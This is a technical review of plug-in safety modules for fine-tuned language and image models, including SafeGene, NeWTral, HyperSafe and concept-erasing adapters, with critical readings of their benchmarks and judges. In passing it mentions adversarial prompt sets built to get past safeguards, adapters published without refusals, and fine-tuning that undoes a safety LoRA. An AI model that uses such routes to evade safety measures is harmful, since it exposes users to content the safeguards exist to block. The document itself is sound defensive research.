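Mou and colleagues call their adapters "plug-and-play", but they applied each one only to the developer's own chat model. They divided fifteen kinds of jailbreak into three groups and trained on one group after another, as a developer might after successive rounds of testing. The attack success rate against Llama on WildJailbreak fell from 18.30% to 10.80%, then 5.75%, then 1.50%, while its MMLU score stayed within 2% of the original. These results make a good case for developers issuing safety updates as small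 files, but a model fine-tuned by someone else is a harder test.

SaLoRA, which Li, Si and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds the safety module before fine-tuning, which avoids the problem of combining two finished changes. The maker builds a fixed module from safety examples, and the fine-tuner then trains the task adapter with that module present, so the adapter can adjust to it. Because the module must be present during training, as Wang and colleagues point out, anyone who wanted to apply SaLoRA to a finished model would have to repeat the fine-tuning, and a downloader seldom has the data for that.

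### SafeGene: one module for many fine-tunes

Wang and colleagues propose SafeGene, a module for models that have already been fine-tuned. The maker does the first three of these steps once for each original model, and the user repeats only the last.

1. **Make a degraded copy.** Fine-tune the aligned model on 320 harmful examples, so that it loses some of its refusals.

2. **Train a repair for that copy.** Attach a rank-64 LoRA to the query and value matrices in every layer, freeze all other weights, and train the LoRA until the degraded copy behaves like the aligned model. The training penalises departures from safe replies to harmful prompts, differences between the two models' output probabilities, and, at half weight, errors on harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues used 3,000 safety examples.

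3. **Select layers.** Run harmful and harmless prompts through the repaired copy and measure the average size of the activations in each layer. Score each layer as

   score = max(0, harmful average − γ × harmless average)

   where γ sets how heavily activity on harmless prompts counts against a layer. Keep the LoRA in the highest-scoring 70% of layers and discard the rest.

4. **Attach and recalibrate.** Add the remaining updates to the target model, each multiplied by its own number α:

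   W' = W_target + αBA

Each α starts at 1. A short training run then adjusts only the α values, using 64 harmful prompts with safe replies and 64 examples from the target's task.

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so recalibration involves fitting about twenty numbers. Training a new rank-64 LoRA would involve fitting more than half a million numbers for one 4096 by 4096 matrix.

The recalibration may not be necessary. On Qwen2.5-7B, Wang and colleagues tested the module with every α left at 1. Averaged over four tasks, ASR on one set of harmful prompts was 49.58% after fine-tuning, 35.95% with the unadjusted module and 34.58% after recalibration. Loading the module without recalibration therefore achieved about nine-tenths of the total reduction. Recalibration also raised task accuracy by about half a point. Someone who downloads the module but has no safety data could skip recalibration and lose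 little, at least on this model, which makes SafeGene more like an ordinary adapter than its description suggests.

The main tests covered five models, three of them from the Qwen family, and each model had its own module. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned every model on four tasks: sorting news articles by topic, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. ASR in the table is an average over the four tasks and three sets of harmful prompts.

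| Model | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR with SafeGene | Change in task accuracy from adding SafeGene (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.69% | 42.86% | 32.48% | +0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.96% | 50.99% | 29.45% | −0.29 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.55% | 41.87% | 32.58% | −0.32 |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.12% | 23.66% | 11.85% | +1.37 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.71% | 40.19% | 35.82% | −0.68 |
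| Mean | 32.21% | 39.91% | 28.44% | +0.06 |

SafeGene's smallest improvement was on Llama-3-8B, where it lowered ASR by 4.37 points. Fine-tuning had raised that model's ASR by only 3.48 points, so the module still reversed all the measured damage. It halved GLM-4-9B's ASR, although fine-tuning had barely raised it. On Qwen3-1.7B, it reversed about 9 of the 13 points that fine-tuning had added. The improvement bears little relation to the damage, so SafeGene seems to add a fairly general tendency to refuse rather than undo the effects of a particular fine-tune.

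A general tendency to refuse could also make a model turn down harmless requests. Mean accuracy was almost the same with the module (90.12%) as without it (90.06%), but a 5.92-point gain for GLM-4-9B on news articles, which restored refusals don't explain, raised the average considerably. In the other nineteen combinations, accuracy fell by only about a quarter of a point on average. However, a news classifier is seldom asked anything that sounds dangerous, and Wang and colleagues advise checking for excessive refusals before deployment.

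### SafeGene against the other repairs

Wang and colleagues also compared SafeGene with Safe LoRA, SafeMERGE and SaLoRA on Qwen2.5-7B. They ran all the methods themselves and left the competing ones at their default settings. ASR here is the average over two of the three sets of harmful prompts.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Mean ASR | Mean task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.42% | not reported |
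| After fine-tuning | 47.46% | 90.78% |
| Safe LoRA | 40.63% | 90.58% |
| SafeMERGE | 37.75% | 90.84% |
| SaLoRA | 36.84% | 90.86% |
| SafeGene | 33.84% | 90.99% |

Only SafeGene brought ASR below that of the original aligned model. SafeMERGE, which also relies on a reusable safety LoRA, came within about four points of it. The comparison is therefore better evidence for adding trained refusals, rather than only correcting the update, than for SafeGene's layer selection and recalibration as the best way to add them.

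Default settings could also have put the competitors at a disadvantage. The CSULoRA experiments showed that Safe LoRA's default threshold suits some models far better than others, so a test on one model is weak evidence of how well Safe LoRA would work with a tuned threshold. Wang and colleagues did give SafeMERGE and SaLoRA the same 3,000 safety examples as SafeGene, which removes one source of unfairness.

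SafeGene had a larger lead in a second comparison, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 32.04% against 42.01% for SafeMERGE. The reported average for SaLoRA, 41.18%, doesn't match its four task results, which average about 46.4%. With the corrected figure, SaLoRA falls behind SafeMERGE on this model, but SafeGene still leads.

### NeWTral: translating an unsafe adapter into a safe one

Unlike SafeGene, which adds nearly the same file to every fine-tune, a repair generator produces a different repair for each one. A few research prototypes of these generators appeared in 2026. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) presents one called NeWTral, which takes a LoRA file and outputs another of the same size with refusals added.

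Unlike most work on safety adapters, NeWTral starts with specialist adapters attached to base models, which never had safety training. Adding an adapter trained only on medical data to such a model produces a medical model that never refuses, so NeWTral has to supply all of the refusals. Its target is the adapter that the publisher would have produced by mixing safety examples into the training data.

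Arazzi and colleagues trained pairs of adapters to teach NeWTral this conversion. They trained one adapter in each pair on specialist data alone and the other on the same data plus safety examples. They did this for ten datasets in each of eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry, and kept two datasets per field for testing. The translator is a set of neural networks, one for each shape of matrix found in the adapters. Each network takes a matrix from the unsafe adapter and predicts the values of the corresponding matrix in the safe one.

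Two designs failed in opposite ways. A network based on flow matching, a technique for learning gradual transformations, moved each adapter only about a quarter of the distance to its safe twin. It preserved nearly all the specialist knowledge but left many harmful replies. A plain feed-forward network moved the adapters further than the full distance. It made the models cautious, but their accuracy on specialist questions fell by 23 points on average because adapters from different fields became nearly the same. Genuinely safe adapters from different fields are almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.085, but after the feed-forward translation the cosine was 0.909.

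NeWTral therefore mixes the two outputs. For each matrix, a small routing network looks at simple statistics, such as the mean and variance of the weights, and outputs a number g between 0 and 1:

repaired matrix = (1 − g) × flow-matching output + g × feed-forward output

On Qwen2.5-7B, the average g ranged from about 0.18 to 0.30 across matrix types, so most of the result came from the gentler translation. The average g was highest in the matrices that differed most between the unsafe and safe adapters.

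Across seven models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, average ASR fell from about 70% to 13%. Adapters trained with safety data from the start had an ASR of about 1.4%. Accuracy on specialist questions fell by 3.7 points after translation, compared with 2.8 for the safety-trained adapters. The repaired and unrepaired models both answered about 80% of harmless questions, so the repaired models had not started refusing everything. When Arazzi and colleagues left a field out of the translator's training, ASR for that field rose by 0.7 to 6.7 points, as measured by Llama Guard.

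Adapters made by other people were harder to repair. Arazzi and colleagues downloaded fourteen from Hugging Face, some made for ordinary tasks and others deliberately published without refusals. NeWTral reduced coherent harmful replies from 49.2% to 34.9%, a drop of less than a third. Twelve adapters improved and two got worse, by 4 and 6 points. Across 1,000 harmful prompts, 207 replies changed from harmful to safe and 61 changed from safe to harmful. Five of the adapters came from chat models but were tested on base models, so the figures don't describe those adapters in normal use. Even so, this test is the closest to what a downloader would do.

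One practical difficulty is that the translator accepts only matrices with the same shapes as those it was trained on, and Arazzi and colleagues trained it on rank-32 adapters. It leaves adapters of other ranks unchanged unless the user first converts them to rank 32, as the researchers did for one rank-64 adapter. A translator made for a base model doesn't fit the chat version either, so its maker would have to train new pairs. The method also doesn't protect against a publisher who designs an adapter to defeat it.

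### Whether one fixed module can serve every fine-tune

Arazzi and colleagues argue that no single safety direction can repair every adapter, because making a medical adapter safe requires a different change from making a legal one safe. For each of the eight fields, they subtracted the unsafe adapter's update from the safe one's to find the correction that safety training had made. The corrections for different fields had an average cosine similarity of only 0.028, compared with 0.207 between an adapter and its safe twin. They conclude that Safe LoRA and similar methods fail because they assume the same correction works for every field.

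The measurement is informative, but the conclusion goes too far. A cosine of 0.207 means that retraining with safety data produced a largely different adapter, even though the specialist data were the same. Much of the "correction" may therefore be ordinary variation between training runs. A useful control would be to train each specialist adapter twice without safety data and compare the differences between runs across fields. If those differences were equally unrelated, the low cosine would be weak evidence about safety.

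Even if the corrections do differ, one fixed correction might still work everywhere, because many changes to the weights can produce the same behaviour. Arazzi and colleagues' own results include evidence of this. Translation moved the model's activations along a single refusal direction, of the kind that SPECTRA writes into a model's weights. The shift was 36.7 units for harmful prompts and 6.1 for harmless specialist questions. A fixed module that pushed activations the same way might suit many fields. SafeGene's results without recalibration give this some support, though its tests used chat models and four simple classification tasks, and most of those models had lost only part of their safety.

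The comparison between NeWTral and the projection methods is inconclusive. Arazzi and colleagues report that CSULoRA lowered the attack success rate from 54.14% to 43.63%, while NeWTral lowered it from 71.39% to 10.46%. But they ran CSULoRA on chat models and NeWTral on base models, so the two started from different adapters. CSULoRA also did far better in its developers' tests, which used other models and data.

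### HyperSafe: generating a side network

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) avoids interference between weight changes by leaving the fine-tuned model's weights alone. It attaches a small side network that reads the model's internal activations while the model processes a prompt, then outputs a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the system returns a refusal. Otherwise, the fine-tuned model answers exactly as it would have without the side network. HyperSafe is therefore close to a filter, except that an ordinary filter reads only text.

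The side network has twelve layers and adds 3% to 4% to the model's parameters. A second network, called a hypernetwork, generates the side network's weights for each fine-tune. The user runs 50 prompts from the model's field through the model and averages the activations in each layer. These averages form a "fingerprint" of the fine-tune, which the hypernetwork takes as input. The whole process takes less than a minute on one GPU and needs no harmful prompts.

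Whoever builds the hypernetwork does most of the work. Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, on 22 datasets. They trained a side network for each fine-tuned model on about 7,000 harmful prompts and prompts from that model's dataset. They then trained the hypernetwork on 18 of the datasets and tested it on the other four, repeating this with different groups until they had tested it on twelve datasets.

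| Average over twelve fine-tunes | Llama-3-8B: fine-tuned | with HyperSafe | Qwen2-7B: fine-tuned | with HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, BeaverTails | 22.4% | 0.1% | 19.2% | 0.1% |
| Harmful replies, AdvBench | 23.3% | 0.0% | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| Harmful replies, HEx-PHI | 22.2% | 0.0% | 30.8% | 0.1% |
| Task score | 69.3 | 68.5 | 73.0 | 72.8 |

These improvements are much larger than SafeGene's, and the training didn't use the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HEx-PHI. For comparison, Aliev and colleagues tried a weight repair called OneShot, which fine-tunes the model again on a single safety example. It nearly eliminated harmful replies on Llama, but it clearly hurt task performance more than leaving the weights unchanged did. The average task score fell from 69.3 to 54.0, with accuracy on science questions dropping from 86.6% to 18.8%.

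HyperSafe's accuracy losses give a rough measure of how often it refuses needlessly. Prompts that the side network lets through get the same answers as before, so a lower score should mostly mean that it blocked prompts the model would have answered correctly. On Llama, accuracy at sorting news articles fell from 94.1% to 90.6%, which implies that HyperSafe blocked at least about 3.5% of the articles, perhaps because news often covers violence and crime. On most other tasks the loss was below half a point. These refusals would probably matter more to someone deploying a model for journalists than to someone deploying a maths tutor.

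A separate side network for each fine-tune may be unnecessary. Aliev and colleagues call this tailoring the advantage over an ordinary filter, which can't detect weaknesses peculiar to one model. Yet when they replaced the prompts from the model's own field with general ones, the average task score on four datasets fell only from 61.6 to 60.1, and harmful replies rose from 0.1% to 0.3%. A side network generated for a LoRA fine-tune also worked unchanged on a model whose weights had all been fine-tuned on the same data. One fixed side network for each original model might do almost as well, and it would be easier to publish because nobody would need the hypernetwork.

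Aliev and colleagues also report that HyperSafe far outperforms Llama Guard 4, a filter with 12 billion parameters, with a harmful rate on BeaverTails of 0.1% against 53.6%. But with no safeguard at all, the worst of their fine-tuned Llama models gave harmful replies to only 41.7% of those prompts, and adding a filter can't raise that rate. The 53.6% must therefore be the share of prompts that Llama Guard failed to flag, many of which the model would have refused anyway. The gap in actual harmful replies is probably much smaller. HyperSafe's harmful training prompts also came from BeaverTails, although the test used different ones.

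Other repair generators could give users more control over what the model refuses. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) proposes using a hypernetwork to generate safety LoRAs for whichever parts of a policy the user selects. This could lead more people to use safety LoRAs, because a novelist and a school, for example, have good reasons to want different refusals.

### What each module asks of its user

| | What the maker prepares for each original model | What the user must have | What the user does |
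|---|---|---|---|
| SaLoRA | A fixed safety module | The task's training data | Fine-tunes with the module in place |
| SafeGene | A safety LoRA | The fine-tuned model, ideally with 64 harmful prompts and 64 task examples | Loads the file and, ideally, adjusts about one number per layer |
| NeWTral | A translator trained on pairs of adapters | The adapter as a separate file, at rank 32 or converted to it | Runs the translator once |
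| HyperSafe | A hypernetwork trained on many fine-tunes | The fine-tuned model and 50 prompts from its field | Generates a side network, then runs it with the model |

SafeGene is the easiest to share. Without recalibration, it is an ordinary LoRA file that can be applied by any software able to load two adapters at once. NeWTral also produces an ordinary LoRA file, but only after a step that took over nine minutes per adapter for a 7B model on Arazzi and colleagues' hardware. HyperSafe needs serving software that gives its side network access to the model's activations, so it suits a company running its own service better than a hobbyist with a desktop chat program.

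All of these methods tie the module to one original model. SafeGene describes its module as reusable across an "architecture-compatible model family", which sounds broader than what Wang and colleagues tested. They made one module for Qwen2.5-7B and another for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and reused each only across fine-tunes of the same model. When a developer releases a new version of the original model, someone has to make the module again. SafeGene needs one small training run for this, but NeWTral and HyperSafe require training dozens of models or adapters first.

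### How much the results depend on the judge

Wang and colleagues scored most replies with Beaver-dam-7B, a moderation model that evaluates a question and its answer together. To check the results, they used Qwen3.5-Flash, a general-purpose model, to evaluate a sample of the Qwen2.5-7B replies. The sample covered 200 prompts from each of three benchmarks for each of four tasks, for a total of 2,400 evaluations.

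| Qwen2.5-7B | ASR according to Beaver-dam-7B | Successful attacks according to Qwen3.5-Flash, out of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 31.7% | 56 (2.3%) |
| After fine-tuning | 42.9% | 80 (3.3%) |
| With SafeGene | 32.5% | 11 (0.5%) |

Both judges rated the model as safer with SafeGene than without it, but their ratings differ on how much fine-tuning reduced safety and how much SafeGene improved it. According to Beaver-dam-7B, fine-tuning made the model much less safe, and SafeGene nearly restored its original safety. According to Qwen3.5-Flash, fine-tuning added one harmful reply in a hundred, and SafeGene made the model about five times safer than the original.

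The instructions to the judges may explain part of the gap. Qwen3.5-Flash was given only the reply, not the question, and was told to judge the content alone. A reply of "Yes" to a question about whether some crime is a good idea would look harmless on its own. Beaver-dam-7B, which was given both, might well mark it as harmful. This matters here because all four tasks teach a model to give very short answers, such as a topic, a sentiment, or a yes or no.

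A judge may rate such replies as unsafe even when they make no sense, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues found with single-letter answers. One of their tasks, BoolQ, was also one of SafeGene's. As Qwen-3-4B's replies became less coherent, Llama Guard rated more of them as harmful, mistaking a loss of capability for a loss of safety. If Beaver-dam-7B makes the same mistake, some of the replies rated harmful after fine-tuning in the SafeGene tests may have been nonsense, and some of SafeGene's benefit may have come from getting the model to write full sentences again. Measuring the replies' coherence would help to separate these effects from real changes in safety.

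Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose that experimenters choose a task whose answers can be checked, pick the training settings that give the best accuracy on it, as a practitioner would, and only then measure safety. They point out that the Safe LoRA and SaLoRA experiments differed in the layers trained, ranks, learning rates, number of passes over the data, harmful questions and judges. Such choices can determine whether a repair looks useful. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' own tests, accuracy was usually highest after the last pass, when the early rise in harmful replies had mostly faded. A researcher who stopped early would find more damage, and so more for a safety adapter to repair, in a model that few people would deploy.

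They also recommend more than one measure of safety. For models trained on Alpaca, Llama Guard's harmfulness ratings and a separate test for refusals led to different conclusions. The disagreement was starker in the NeWTral results for Qwen2.5-7B adapters that Arazzi and colleagues trained with safety data. Llama Guard classified 19.06% of the replies to harmful prompts as unsafe, but a keyword check found that only 0.81% lacked a refusal.

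ASR can vary widely even when the judge is the same. Wang and colleagues and Aliev and colleagues both used Beaver-dam-7B to score the original Llama-3-8B chat model on harmful prompts from BeaverTails. Wang and colleagues report an ASR of 40.74% on 1,733 prompts, while Aliev and colleagues report 4.0% on 700. The choice of prompts presumably accounts for much of the difference, which is larger than the improvement SafeGene made on any model. SaLoRA's results also vary between papers. It lowered ASR from 47.46% to 36.84% in Wang and colleagues' tests but made no improvement in Arazzi and colleagues', where ASR was 54.14% without it and 54.48% with it. Comparing these modules would require testing them on the same fine-tuned model, with the same prompts and judge.

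## Safety modules for image generators

Users of open image generators already share small add-ons for styles, characters and picture quality, so a safety module could come in a form they know how to install. Most of these generators, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX, are diffusion models. A text encoder, often CLIP, turns the prompt into a list of vectors. A second network, the denoiser, then starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, using the vectors to predict what to remove.

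A negative embedding changes the text that the denoiser steers away from, while a concept-erasing adapter changes the denoiser's weights.

### Negative embeddings

At each step the denoiser normally makes one prediction with the user's prompt and another with an empty prompt, and the software exaggerates the difference between them. A negative prompt describes what the user doesn't want, and its embedding replaces that of the empty prompt, as *SAFREE* (2024) sets out. The usual formula is

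prediction used = n + s × (p − n)

where p is the prediction with the user's prompt, n is the prediction with the negative prompt, and s is the guidance scale, often about 7.5. Suppose that one number in the prediction measures how much blur a step would add. If it is 0.1 for the user's prompt and 0 for an empty one, the result is 0.75, so the picture becomes blurrier. If the negative prompt is "blurry" and its value is 0.5, the result is 0.5 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −2.5, and the step removes blur.

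A negative embedding is a learned token for use in the negative prompt. One way to make it is textual inversion, in which the maker collects example images, freezes the model, and adjusts only the token's vector until the token makes the model draw similar images. For Stable Diffusion 1.x the vector has 768 numbers, so the file can be a few kilobytes. The embedding should work on any fine-tune that kept the original text encoder, because the token depends on that encoder's vocabulary.

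*Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) applies this technique to safety. According to the paper, negative prompts in ordinary words add little protection to a model that has already had a harmful concept erased. This is presumably because the words no longer lead to the concept. The paper replaces them with a token learned from harmful images.

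### Concept-erasing adapters

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced ESD, which fine-tunes the denoiser until it no longer generates a named concept. Many later methods reuse its training objective. Because ESD changes the model's own weights, the owner of each fine-tuned model would have to run it again.

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, put the erasure in a separate file. For a layer that turns an input x into Wx, their adapter adds one more term:

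y = Wx + (a · x) b

The trained vector a determines how strongly the adapter responds to the input, and the trained vector b is the change it makes. The adapter is a rank-1 LoRA and adds about 0.05% to the model's size when spread across the denoiser's layers.

Training has two objectives. For prompts that name the concept, the adapted model should predict

blank − η × (concept − blank)

where "blank" and "concept" are the original model's predictions for an empty prompt and for the concept, and η sets the strength of the erasure. This is what the guidance formula gives when the prompt is blank, the concept is the negative prompt, and s = 1 + η. The adapter therefore learns to do permanently what a negative prompt does for one picture. For other prompts, the adapted model should predict what the original did. Lyu and colleagues sample these prompts mostly from concepts far from the target,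 so that synonyms of the target can still change.

The adapter's strength also varies with each prompt. The software compares the prompt with the erased concept, both by overall meaning and by shared words, and uses the higher score as the strength. A prompt for a Picasso therefore barely activates an adapter that erases Van Gogh.

Lyu and colleagues first tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Erasing Snoopy with the adapter lowered the score for how well images matched "Snoopy" from 74.43 to 55.48. ESD lowered it further, to 44.50, but did much more damage to other subjects. The researchers measured that damage by FID, a distance between the erased model's images and the original's. The FID was 28 for Mickey Mouse and 10 for dogs with the adapter, compared with 129 and 46 with ESD. When they erased three cartoon characters instead of one, the FID for Pikachu rose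 from 19 to 33 with the adapters and from 72 to 137 with ESD.

CLIP still matched about 80% of the adapter's images to Snoopy rather than to the blank replacement, compared with 22% of ESD's, so by this measure the adapter erased the character less completely. Lyu and colleagues consider the erasure sufficient because their sample images no longer show Snoopy. With an adapter for erasing nudity, a detector found 85.3% fewer exposed body parts in images generated from I2P, a set of about 4,700 prompts likely to produce inappropriate images.

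Someone who loads the file as an ordinary LoRA would lose the variable strength. In a test that erased Mickey Mouse, removing the variable strength made the erasure stronger but raised the distance for dogs from 7 to 17 and for Snoopy from 31 to 50. To get the advertised behaviour, the user needs both the file and software that supports the method.

### Moving an eraser to someone else's fine-tune

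Lyu and colleagues trained concept-erasing adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and moved them, without retraining, to version 1.5 and the popular community models ChilloutMix, Realistic Vision and DreamShaper-8. They report that this worked, but they show only sample images and give no erasure rates for the community models. In some images, an adapter meant to erase cats turned cat-like characters into people who still had cat ears.

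The nudity adapter transferred less well. On community models, it failed to clothe the characters at normal strength, so Lyu and colleagues had to double it by hand. Their settings for the main nudity experiments also specify double strength, so a user who loaded the adapter with default settings might not get the 85.3% reduction even on the original model.

An adapter takes about 1.2 GPU-hours to train per concept, compared with 0.7 for ESD, so it saves training time only if it can be reused on at least two models.

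*Safety Alignment Backfires* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) provides the numbers missing from Lyu and colleagues' transfer tests, although Kim and Choi's team fine-tuned the models themselves. They trained safety LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two erasing methods, ESD and SDD. They then fine-tuned the model on three sets of anime-style pictures, none with overt nudity, either with the safety LoRA in place or before adding it. The table gives the share of images with exposed body parts for explicit and suggestive prompts, with results for fine-tuned models averaged over the three sets.

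| Model | ESD | SDD |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no safety LoRA | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Fine-tuned, no safety LoRA | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Original with safety LoRA | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the safety LoRA in place | 17.1% | 29.1% |
| Fine-tuned separately, safety LoRA added afterwards | 6.1% | 1.8% |

A safety LoRA made for the original model thus worked almost as well, or better, on fine-tunes it wasn't trained on. The safeguard weakened when a model was fine-tuned with the safety LoRA already in place. Kim and colleagues subtracted the resulting fine-tuning update from the original model, and this suppressed nudity, which suggests that the update had partly learned to reverse the safety LoRA. An update trained separately has no safety LoRA to reverse. People who train style LoRAs on the plain original model already work this way without knowing it, which is good news for sharing safety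 LoRAs.

Other harms were harder to erase. On a set of prompts for harmful images, a classifier judged 82.0% of the original model's images inappropriate. The ESD safety LoRA lowered this to 41.4%, and the rate was 48.7% when the LoRA was applied to separately trained fine-tunes. These fine-tunes were all fairly light, and a community model merged from many others may have moved much further from the original.

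Transfer to a new architecture is even harder. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that researchers designed most erasure methods for Stable Diffusion 1.x and tested them mainly on it. *ForceForget* (2026) presents a safety adapter for the layers through which Stable Diffusion's denoiser reads the prompt. The method also works on the larger SDXL when trained on it, but the adapter can't be applied directly to FLUX, which processes text and image together. Negative embeddings are also hard to use with FLUX. Kim and colleagues mention that FLUX.1 [dev] learned during training to produce the guided prediction directly, so in normal use there is no empty-prompt prediction for a negative embedding to replace.

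### Erasing a concept in the text encoder

Different image generators often use the same text encoder, so a concept eraser built into the encoder could work in more of them. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) shows this with sample images from DreamShaper in which a modified encoder removed the Eiffel Tower. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) says that a CLIP encoder with concepts erased can be moved to another model as long as that model also uses CLIP.

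*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence of transfer. Its method, HiRM, trains the CLIP text encoder on words for the unwanted concept until the encoder's final output for those words points in random directions. The training changes only the weights of the encoder's first block, where earlier research had located visual attributes. Editing that block to scramble its own output, rather than the encoder's final output, had badly damaged unrelated images, because early layers hold basic features that many concepts share.

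On Stable Diffusion 1.4, HiRM reduced the share of I2P prompts that produced nudity from 17.80% to 0.96%. Lee and colleagues then put the encoder HiRM had modified into FLUX.1 [dev] without further training. The table compares this transferred encoder with erasers trained on FLUX itself. Ring-A-Bell and MMA are sets of prompts designed to get past safeguards. The last column shows how well ordinary images match their captions.

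| FLUX.1 [dev] | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Nudity, MMA | Nudity, I2P | Caption match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No eraser | 88.42% | 25.40% | 4.49% | 0.308 |
| HiRM encoder, not trained on FLUX | 37.89% | 9.70% | 3.23% | 0.308 |
| EraseAnything, trained on FLUX | 29.47% | 6.60% | 2.64% | 0.305 |
| Concept Ablation, trained on FLUX | 11.58% | 3.20% | 1.83% | 0.302 |
| EraseAnything plus HiRM encoder | 3.16% | 2.50% | 1.57% | 0.305 |

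The transplanted encoder more than halved nudity on both sets of adversarial prompts without reducing caption match, but erasers trained on FLUX did better. FLUX also encodes prompts with T5, a second text encoder that HiRM leaves unchanged, which may explain much of the remaining nudity. The combination in the last row is the most impressive result, and suggests that a portable module is more useful alongside a model-specific eraser than in place of one.

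Lee and colleagues also tried the encoder with a version of Stable Diffusion that had a LoRA for making pictures more attractive. The encoder removed dogs while leaving cats and backgrounds largely intact, but the evidence is again a set of sample images.

Some newer methods erase concepts more thoroughly but do not address transfer to community models. *UnHype* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to generate an erasing LoRA for each prompt. On FLUX, its images triggered fewer than a sixth as many nudity detections as EraseAnything's.

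### Adapters for particular kinds of harm

Most of this work is about nudity, which is only part of what a safety module might have to block. In a 2025 workshop paper, Kizitskyi and Turuta tested whether an adapter for one category of harm works better than a general one. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and had a language model write a harmless counterpart for each harmful prompt. They then trained LoRAs to bring the model's internal representations of harmful prompts closer to those of harmless ones. One LoRA covered all categories, and another changed only the representations of prompts about self-harm.

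Harmful prompts led to unsafe images 31% of the time without an adapter, 16% with the general LoRA and 8% with the self-harm LoRA. Kizitskyi and Turuta conclude that specialised adapters outperform "traditional general filtering methods", but their results table contains no separate filter, so the comparison is only between two LoRAs. The comparison may also be unfair, because they describe the specialised LoRA's result as applying to one category but calculate its 74% improvement from the same 31% baseline as the general LoRA's. If self-harm prompts led to unsafe images less than 31% of the time without an adapter, the specialised LoRA's advantage would be smaller.

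Another weakness is that an automatic classifier scored the results. It was trained to separate normal images from "not safe for work" ones, so it may miss many depictions of self-harm. Kizitskyi and Turuta also did not test the adapters on other people's fine-tuned models.

There is still good reason to expect specialisation to help. *Gaussian Core LoRA* (2026) argues that a broad unsafe concept can take several distinct forms inside a model, each needing a different correction. A single fixed LoRA tends to average these corrections, so it misses some forms and disturbs harmless content. The paper proposes an adapter that changes with the prompt.

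Separate adapters would also let users choose which harms to block, but loading many of them can degrade unrelated content. When Lee and colleagues averaged six LoRAs that each erased one painting style, the combination still blocked those styles 88% of the time. Accuracy on other styles fell to about 66%, although objects were almost unaffected. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) instead uses one external module, SafePatch, for all seven harm categories in I2P, and reports more even protection across them than the best earlier method, with image quality close to the original model's.

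### Why people install quality embeddings

Negative embeddings for quality and for safety differ only in what they steer the model away from. *ReNeg* (2024) trains a negative embedding to make images look better and follow the prompt more closely. It can also adapt the embedding to each prompt, since "cartoonish" is worth avoiding in a photograph but not in a cartoon.

A quality embedding directly benefits the person making the pictures, often in the first image. Negative prompts for quality are so routine that Lyu and colleagues used a stock list, including "bad anatomy" and "missing fingers", in nearly all their erasure experiments. A safety embedding doesn't help someone whose pictures were already harmless, and it hinders someone who wants the content it blocks.

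Some users would still benefit from a safety module. The I2P prompts come from a website where people share prompts they have used, and many don't mention nudity. A children's illustrator or a teacher would be glad to avoid unexpected nudity, much as the owner of an accidentally weakened chatbot might want its refusals back. But users of image generators must first know that the problem exists, and they may find it easier to discard the occasional bad picture than to look for a module.

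There are too few public usage figures to measure the difference. In June 2026, Hugging Face's *embed/negative* page, which hosts a collection of negative embeddings, listed downloads as not tracked but showed that 98 Spaces (small applications hosted on the site) used the collection. Several of the Spaces named on the page appear to be copies of one image-making program, DiffuseCraft, so far fewer than 98 developers may have chosen the embeddings independently. Without a matching count for safety embeddings, the figure shows only that quality embeddings are in regular use and that many people may get them through an application instead of downloading them individually.

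Applications can also spread safety embeddings. Civitai already applies some automatically in its image generator, and Lee and colleagues intend HiRM for services that a provider or platform controls.

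## What merging, compression and removal do to a safety module

People who download open models often combine them, compress them to fit a smaller computer or train them further, then publish the result. A safety module may therefore end up in a model that the module's maker never tested.

### Newer versions and other architectures

Wang and colleagues limit SafeGene to models with a compatible architecture and the same insertion points (the matrices to which the LoRA attaches), and leave transfer between dissimilar models to future work. None of the SafeGene, NeWTral and HyperSafe papers tests a finished module on the next version of a model. The HiRM text encoder worked in two image generators, but only because both use CLIP.

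New versions of a base model are a particular risk because the matrix shapes often stay the same, so software loads an outdated adapter file without an error. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, studied this problem with adapters for ordinary skills. One adapter's Hugging Face page listed it as compatible with Llama-3.1, but its configuration file named Llama-3. When they added it to a merge of four suitable adapters, accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 61.5% to 38.1%.

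A quick trial would have missed the problem. On ten short prompts, Llama-3.1 chose the same next token with and without the adapter 80% of the time, a rate at least as high as with any of the four suitable adapters. The version mismatch may not be the only cause of the damage, because the adapter's total change to the weights was almost three times as large as the largest change made by a suitable adapter, and Aharon and colleagues don't report how it performs on Llama-3.

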